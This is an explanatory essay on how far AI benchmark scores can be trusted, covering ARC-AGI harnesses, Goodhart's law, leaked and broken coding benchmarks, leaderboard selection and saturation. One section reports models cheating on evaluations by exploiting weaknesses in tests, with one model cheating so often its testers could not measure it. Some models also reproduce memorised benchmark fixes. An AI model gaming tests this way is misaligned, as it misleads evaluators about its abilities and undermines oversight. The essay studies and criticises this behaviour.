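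The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the coloured grids but used puzzles that need several steps or several rules at once, so a typical puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, and at least two of them solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May. By the end of the year, the competition winner had reached 24%, according to ARC Prize, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

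Some of that rise may have come from practice. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in its puzzles, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model must have seen ARC material in training, though that doesn't show how much the material helped. But a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not.

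ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A game takes most people a few minutes. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

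The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is roughly

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

so a model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Squaring is a choice, and without it the first model would get 50%. But squaring can't explain why the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%. The testers stopped each attempt at about five times the human number of actions, so any level a model finished was worth at least about 4%. A model that finished only the opening level of every game, at human efficiency, would have scored 6.7%. Opus 4.6 was failing to finish almost everything.

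The foundation's usual summary, "Humans can solve 100%", means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The foundation kept games that some people could finish, much as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models couldn't answer. Either choice affects the gap between human and machine scores.

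### What did the two harnesses measure?

OpenAI made that estimate while criticising the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which seemed odd for a model that had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too.

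OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but neither setting contains any hint about how to play the games.

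The foundation had originally planned to have no harness on its official leaderboard, because clever programmers can build their own knowledge of the games into one. It had good reason to worry. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, while on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores from September 2026, for different settings of how hard the model thinks:

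| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

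So the Standard score seems to depend partly on how well a model leaves notes for itself. It is as if a new chess player took over after every move, knowing only the moves so far and what the last player had written down. Writing good notes is a somewhat different skill from learning chess. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to cope with it, and that using one interface for everyone makes comparisons between companies fair. Both points are reasonable, but the adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier reasoning.

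TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, even though it played public games that are easier than the ones Astra played. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization", which doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the adapter.

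### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra generally intelligent

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so people who gave up don't make it easier to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but it says Astra has surpassed human efficiency on them.

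ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, telling reporters that people might one day look back and say that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model.

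Chollet's definition gives another reason for caution, because the score leaves out most of the prior knowledge and experience he wanted to divide by. It counts the actions a model takes in a game but not its earlier training, which for Astra included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games are meant to be so unfamiliar that this training doesn't help, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check that. The Gemini episode shows that the same assumption failed for the earlier puzzles.

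This scoring also doesn't penalize a model for deliberating between actions, however long it takes. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Astra is more efficient than people when measured by moves, but much less efficient when measured by money. Chollet's idea of experience is closer to moves than to money, but his definition doesn't say how to combine the two into one number.

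### Three other ways to start from a definition

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability in depth, while *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes testing a broad range. Under its definition, an AI counts as AGI if it has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at using them. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of the hierarchy John Carroll built from studies of people's test scores. They divided it into ten areas, such as general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

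This definition specifies who AI is compared with and which abilities count, but not how to weight them. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, maths, and reading and writing, but none of the 10 for storing new long-term memories. Someone who cared only about schoolwork could count just the first three abilities and report a score of 97%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. They warn that a total can mislead, since a model that scores 90% could still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

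The theory behind these tests has a lot of support, but most of the evidence comes from how people differ from one another. When Ilić and Gignac tried to sort language models' scores into four groups from human psychology, the groups didn't fit. A list of human abilities may still be a sensible list of things to check, even if those abilities are unrelated in the models. But then the total is only a count of checks passed, and the theory no longer gives a reason to treat it as an amount of one thing.

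*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in 2026, lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to models and to a broad sample of adults, then report where each model falls within the range of human scores for each faculty. This defines "human level" much more precisely than a single figure for human performance would, and reporting the ten results separately avoids having to weight them.

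Someone still has to decide which tasks represent social cognition, and a model might do better than most people on one reasonable set and worse on another. At publication, the framework was more of a plan than a test. DeepMind offered prizes for new benchmarks in five of the faculties, including learning and attention, because they lacked good tests. Until those tests exist and researchers have checked them on models, there isn't much to validate.

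*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the best validation of the three. It defines 18 kinds of demand that an item can make, rather than intelligence as a whole. Examples are logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. Each has a rubric for rating it from 0 upwards, and GPT-4o applies the rubrics to every item. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Item response theory works similarly, but it infers an item's difficulty from the models' answers, whereas here GPT-4o rates the item by reading it.

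Suppose a chemistry question rates 4 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge. A model with abilities of 3 for reasoning and 5 for knowledge will probably get it wrong, and a model with 5 for reasoning and 3 for knowledge will probably get it right, even if both have the same average on a leaderboard. The scales can also show when a benchmark has a misleading name. One set of civil service exam questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also required a good deal of knowledge and metacognition.

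To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues used them to rate items from 63 tasks, ran 15 language models on the items, and trained a simple program to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would get a given item right. The program predicted better than more opaque methods that used the text of the items, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had never seen. This is the kind of evidence that premise 3 of the map-territory argument requires, because it shows results carrying over from chosen tasks to others.

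This evidence is limited because the new tasks were still benchmark questions with answers that someone could mark. The scales also involve arbitrary choices. Another team might have written 12 scales or 30, and the step from 2 to 3 in reasoning may not be as big as the step from 3 to 4. But a bad choice here should make the predictions worse, whereas no prediction would fail if someone changed the weights in Hendrycks's total.

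### When a model reaches the top

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated in about six months, at least on the adapter. People tend to think either that the models acquired the ability the test was built to measure, or that the test didn't measure that ability and the models found some other way to score well.

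ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are both supposed to test how well a system copes with novelty, so comparing scores on them should help decide between the readings. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that had really learned to handle unfamiliar problems should not do so much worse when the problems become games, so the drop seems to strongly support the second reading, but OpenAI's experiment shows that part of it was due to missing memory rather than missing ability. With its memory intact, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

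ARC Prize's critics could also object that the foundation builds a harder test each time a model passes, and that it describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target. If no score could ever count as AGI, the tests can't support the claim that AGI hasn't arrived either. I think the foundation has a fair answer as long as each new test checks something its definition already included. "Any skill a human can" acquire covers more than small games with fixed rules. That answer would no longer hold if the foundation added requirements that most people couldn't meet, and its interest in testing "open-ended innovation" next comes close to that.

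Further experiments could distinguish between the two readings. In the most direct one, a separate team would use the same definition to design games that look and play nothing like the existing ones, perhaps with sound or text instead of grids, and with rules that involve chance. The team would publish the human results and its predictions before any model had played. If Astra learned these games in about as many actions as people needed, that would be strong evidence that it had acquired a fairly general ability to learn. If it fell back towards the scores of early 2026 with its memory settings unchanged, it had probably learned something specific to ARC's style of game.

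Researchers could also test a model by reversing one rule in games it plays well, so that the player can move through walls but not across open floor. A person would be confused for a few moves and then adapt, but a model that relied on familiar patterns would keep trying to cross the open floor.

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like games in its training and one without, and compare them on new games. Only the companies that build the models can do that, and they rarely disclose what was in the training data.

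## What happens to a score once developers aim at it?

A developer may train a model on ARC-style games without meaning to deceive anyone. High scores attract customers and investors, so companies work to raise them, and some of that work raises the score without adding much of the ability the test was meant to measure. Economists had the same problem with the money supply in the 1970s.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four ways to fail

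Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it to control the economy. Suppose spending has risen and fallen with bank deposits for years, and a central bank tries to slow spending by capping deposits. Banks can move customers into accounts the cap doesn't cover. Deposits stop growing while people keep spending, so the old relationship fails. Most people quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this version to Strathern (1997). It is stronger than the original, because Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

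The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This distortion does harm beyond making the number less reliable. A school that drills pupils for an exam makes the marks less informative and also loses time for other lessons. An AI company that concentrates on competition maths to raise its benchmark scores may neglect things its customers need.

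Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for anything else that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.
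- Extremal: a relationship that held for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.
- Causal: someone changes the score, or something that feeds into it, without changing the ability. A teacher who alters marks adds nothing to what the pupils know.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own ends. When the authorities in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

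*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that you can't tell from a suspicious score which mechanism produced it. A model may do worse on a rebuilt test because it was lucky the first time, because it had memorised the old questions, or because the new questions are harder.

### The arithmetic of picking a winner

The regressional mechanism needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose score and ability correlate at 0.8 across a large group of models, both follow bell curves, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. The expected ability of a model is then 0.8 times its score, so for a model that scores 3 standard deviations above average it is

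0.8 × 3 = 2.4

Suppose benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.8 with ability. Models that score 3 standard deviations above the mean will then average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability. This gap appears even though the test isn't biased, because a model usually needs both ability and luck to score that high, and the luck won't carry over to other work. Individual models vary around 2.4 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so about 95% of models with that score have an ability between 1.2 and 3.6.

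Picking the top scorer is still the best choice for someone who knows nothing else about the models, although a model that scores 2 has an expected ability of only 1.6. Scores are less informative within a shortlist. Among models that score above 2, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.41, even though the test is the same. Their scores are so close together that luck accounts for more of their order than it does among all models.

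Developers can also weaken the correlation between score and ability. If a score is ability plus noise, with variances of 1 and 0.5625, the correlation is 1 ÷ √1.5625 = 0.8, as before. Suppose developers then drill their models on similar questions, which adds points but no ability. If every model gains the same number of points, the correlation and the order of the models don't change. If the added points vary between developers as widely as ability does, the correlation falls to 1 ÷ √2.5625, or about 0.62. If they vary twice as widely, it falls to 0.42. Drilling therefore makes scores less reliable for ranking models when some developers gain more points from it than others.

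Under some conditions, selecting more strictly for high scores produces worse results. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether this happens depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Suppose score and ability have a correlation of 0.8 across 10,000 models, except for ten models of average ability that have seen the answers and score 5 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting only the ten highest scorers would then probably pick those ten average models.

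| The buyer accepts scores above | Average ability of the accepted models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

If the leak affects ten models in 10,000, it barely changes the overall correlation, and a buyer with modest standards hardly notices it. But a very strict buyer ends up with almost nothing but leaked models.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

The best-documented benchmark leak is in coding. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

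*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests for 35.5% required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for another 18.8% checked for features missing from the description.

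The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It chose ones that a strong model struggled with, so impossible problems were bound to be overrepresented. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, though the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, occasionally word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, though OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

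The leaks and the flaws are worse in combination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that follows the description will fail a problem like that unless it has memorized the original fix. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the top score rose over the previous six months.

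OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The audit doesn't quite establish that, because it didn't measure how many points the leaks had added or test the models on equivalent unseen problems. But it gives good reason to ignore small differences near the top. Flawed questions matter little when the best model scores 30%, since they lower every model's score about equally, but at 80% they make up much of the remaining points.

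OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to it, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

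A score of 80.3% means the top model passed 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. A model might have passed others by guessing or from memory. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

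Expert mathematicians make mistakes too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard maths problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Publishing the best of 27

A developer can raise its published score without training anything, by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers did this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could test versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

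Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. But the public may not get the winner, because the site didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company sold.

Votes and prompts from the site are also useful for training, and companies got very unequal amounts of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain doesn't show whether the model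 got better at anything else. This is the unequal drilling that lowers a correlation from 0.8 to 0.62, and the leaderboard's own policies made it more unequal.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and they credit the organisers with maintaining a valuable service under heavy demands. Their main proposal, which would take little effort to adopt, is to publish every score, including those of private versions.

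### When the model does the gaming

In these cases people do the optimising, but a model trained to score highly may look for shortcuts by itself. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting weaknesses in the tests instead of doing the task as METR intended.

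METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is about 24 times as long, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four to seven months, the choice of marking rule makes as much difference as a year and a half to nearly three years of progress.

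Leaving out the attempts doesn't solve the problem. According to R&D World, doing so gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Marking the attempts as failures probably makes the horizon too short, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without one. Marking them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

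Sol was an extreme case of a common behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *The Automated Understudy*, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. Finding a loophole takes skill, and that skill matters for safety, but it isn't what a time horizon is supposed to measure.

### The ranking that survived

ImageNet is a good case for checking whether aiming at a test ruins it, because researchers spent most of a decade tuning image classifiers to do well on the same photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure closely, down to the photo website, the dates of the pictures and the instructions to labellers.

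Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points, a loss comparable to about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed. Of all the models, the one ranked first fell to third, the one ranked fourth rose to first, and those ranked 21st, 30th and 64th stayed exactly where they were. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

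Each extra point a model scored on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one, and 1.69 points in the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. If later models had scored higher by fitting the particular photographs in the old test, their advantage should have shrunk on new photographs, not grown. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was unlikely to have caused the drop. They could recover almost the original accuracies by using only the easiest of their new images, so the new test was probably just slightly harder.

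In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other method on ImageNet, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits the result with starting the deep learning revolution. When researchers rebuilt the comparison, AlexNet beat an older kind of classifier by 21.4 points on the original images and by 19.9 on the new ones. The exact margins mean little, because the researchers' copy of the older method was weaker than the published one. But AlexNet's lead, which changed the field's direction, did not depend on the particular photographs in the original test.

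Quanta Magazine reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Part of his answer is that rankings replicate even when scores don't. Benjamin Recht goes further in his blog post *Benchmarking Culture*, writing that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation. Its researchers can't prove that a method will work on new examples, so they persuade one another with shared data and common tasks. Critics who want to abandon benchmarks would have to say how else researchers could do this.

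The ImageNet result is the strongest evidence in this debate that a score can stay meaningful after developers have aimed at it for years, but it doesn't necessarily apply to language models. The image researchers adjusted their models after seeing test scores, each of which revealed a little about the test, though they didn't train on the test photographs. A language model trained on web pages that contain the answers has a much bigger advantage, and the size of that advantage differs from company to company. Sühr and colleagues similarly argued that stable rankings depend on shared training data.

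In 2024, Hardt and two colleagues proposed giving every model the same extra training on the kind of task in the test before comparing them. One family of models may look better just because its developer included more of that training, and training them all equally removes the advantage. The scores no longer describe the models as released, but the ranking should be fairer.

### Running out of room

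Even a test that nobody has gamed becomes saturated once models improve enough. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Their saturation index gets closer to 1 as the gap between the best and fifth-best models shrinks relative to the margin of error.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. The usual formula puts the standard error of that difference at 0.44 points, so the gap is clearly real. To stop a few very large tests from dominating the study, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. The test then counts as having 100 questions, the error grows to 4.4 points, and the index comes out at about 0.8, which they class as high saturation. When they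 used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the study's five categories.

The finding that older benchmarks are more often saturated is also tentative. The saturated share rises from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping a test secret protects it from saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were secret, which is too few to tell.

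Scores can bunch at the top of a valid test because models have mastered the task, but they look the same when the questions have leaked. The usual response is a harder test. *BYOB*, a newsletter article, gives the example of BIG-Bench Hard, where models came close to perfect scores on many tasks. On its replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model scored 23.9%. That drop doesn't show whether the earlier success was real, since the new questions were meant to be harder. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the field is now much better at raising scores than at building tests worth doing well on.

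### What can people still use the scores for?

Large score gaps between models of the same period are the most reliable, provided their developers had similar chances to prepare. Equal preparation raises all the scores together without changing their order, as seems to have happened on ImageNet. A two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is less reliable, because a handful of leaked problems could explain it.

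Comparisons between models from different years are weaker. A benchmark published in 2022, along with later discussion of it, has had far more time to enter a 2026 model's training data than a 2023 model's, which usually gives the newer model an advantage. Testing both on questions written after they finished training would remove most of that advantage.

The level of a score holds up least well. ImageNet accuracies fell by more than ten points when researchers repeated the same procedure with different photographs, so a figure like "83% accurate" depends on the photographs as well as the model. Claims about human-level ability based on such a figure rely on the part of the result that failed to replicate.

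A low score on an old test can be more informative than a high one, because developers want high scores and most forms of gaming push scores up. If a new model gets 60% where its rivals get 95%, and the questions and test harness are sound, something is probably wrong with the model. A saturated benchmark can reveal such problems for years, even though it can't identify the best model.

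## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

Instrumentalists defend benchmarks by arguing that models with higher scores will do useful work better, a claim researchers can test. The easiest first test uses a leaderboard that includes some benchmarks imitating paid work, because anyone can check how well the other scores predict scores on those benchmarks.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with twelve benchmarks and 421 usable model configurations (each is one model at one setting of reasoning effort). Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic: GDPval, which uses tasks from professional jobs; Terminal-Bench, in which a model works at a computer's command line; and two in which a model uses software tools to deal with customers' requests. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding.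 The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks share something with one another that they don't share with the other eight. If they measured a separate ability to do paid work, they should form their own factor, but they didn't. A second factor had to explain as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks to stand out from random data, and the strongest candidate explained only 0.91. Removing the trend over time didn't change this result.

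For the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). So the benchmarks contain some information that a single average leaves out.

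The tests give different results because one checks whether a link is strong enough to count as a factor, while the other checks whether it improves predictions. Imagine 96 pupils whose marks mostly rise and fall together, with a faint extra link between French and German. The link may be too weak to count as a factor, but a teacher who knows a pupil's German mark can still guess the French mark slightly better. The improved predictions don't mean that paid work needs a separate ability, because the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The three factors' advantage also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse.

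For an instrumentalist, the 77% matters more than the disagreement. It is high, but release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance. The trend over time doesn't help a buyer compare two models released in the same month, so the average would probably separate those models less well than 77% suggests. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. The predicted outcome was always another benchmark score, so the result doesn't show how models perform in actual use.

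Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, found that standard rankings were a poor guide to how well models did routine office jobs, such as searching files and pulling sales figures out of a database. Roig tested 35 configurations and changed the data each time so that models couldn't rely on memory. Some newer Llama and Qwen models did no better than older ones. But nearly all the models were open-weight, and the only one from a leading closed developer was the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Roig also works for Kamiwaza, a company promoting its own index. The results are a reason for caution when choosing cheap models for simple jobs, but they provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

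### Two sound results that don't join up

People often combine several studies to get from a benchmark score to a decision. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the combined argument can fail even when every study is sound. Reynolds uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" to discuss whether a particular inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is justified. A score may justify a prediction about more questions of the same kind but not one about open-ended professional work, so it makes no sense to call a benchmark projectible in general.

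In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will be reliable, because the tool has to find the relevant cases itself, which the benchmark never tested. If the tool misses a controlling case, one that courts have to follow, on 20% of requests, a fifth of the finished memos would have a serious defect even though both studies are correct. The lawyers wouldn't catch the omission, because a missing case leaves no false citation and nobody has asked them to repeat the search.

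Reynolds suggests recording the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for each study. In the legal example, the system changes from a bare model to a model with a search tool, and the outcome changes from correct answers to invented citations. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents. Researchers tested two of these products, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

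Matching all five things isn't always enough, because an average can hide a difference between models. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review all of them.

| | Flawed drafts | Flawed drafts the lawyers catch | Flawed memos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Strong model | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 flawed drafts, or 90%, but more of the bad memos they miss come from the strong model than from the weak one. The strong model's flaws are mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the weak model mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. Applying the 90% rate to both models would wrongly predict four bad memos from the weak model and one from the strong one. A benchmark could therefore rank the two models' drafts correctly and still rank the finished memos in the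 wrong order.

A law firm can avoid the problem by testing the whole procedure on a sample of its own requests. But as Reynolds points out, such a test replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it. The firm would learn which tool suits its requests whether or not the benchmark predicted anything. The benchmark might still save money by showing which tools are worth testing.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

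METR (2026) checked one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, fairly directly against the judgment of maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to merge into an open-source project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing which changes came from AI. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

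The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even on that scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR estimates that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were clumsy or ignored the project's style, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

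A rise in the benchmark score didn't always mean a similar rise in acceptable work. Claude Opus 4 passed more of the automatic tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor code quality. Across the five models, maintainers' scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers that evidence weak because the difference shrinks to about 4 points when only the best models of their time are included.

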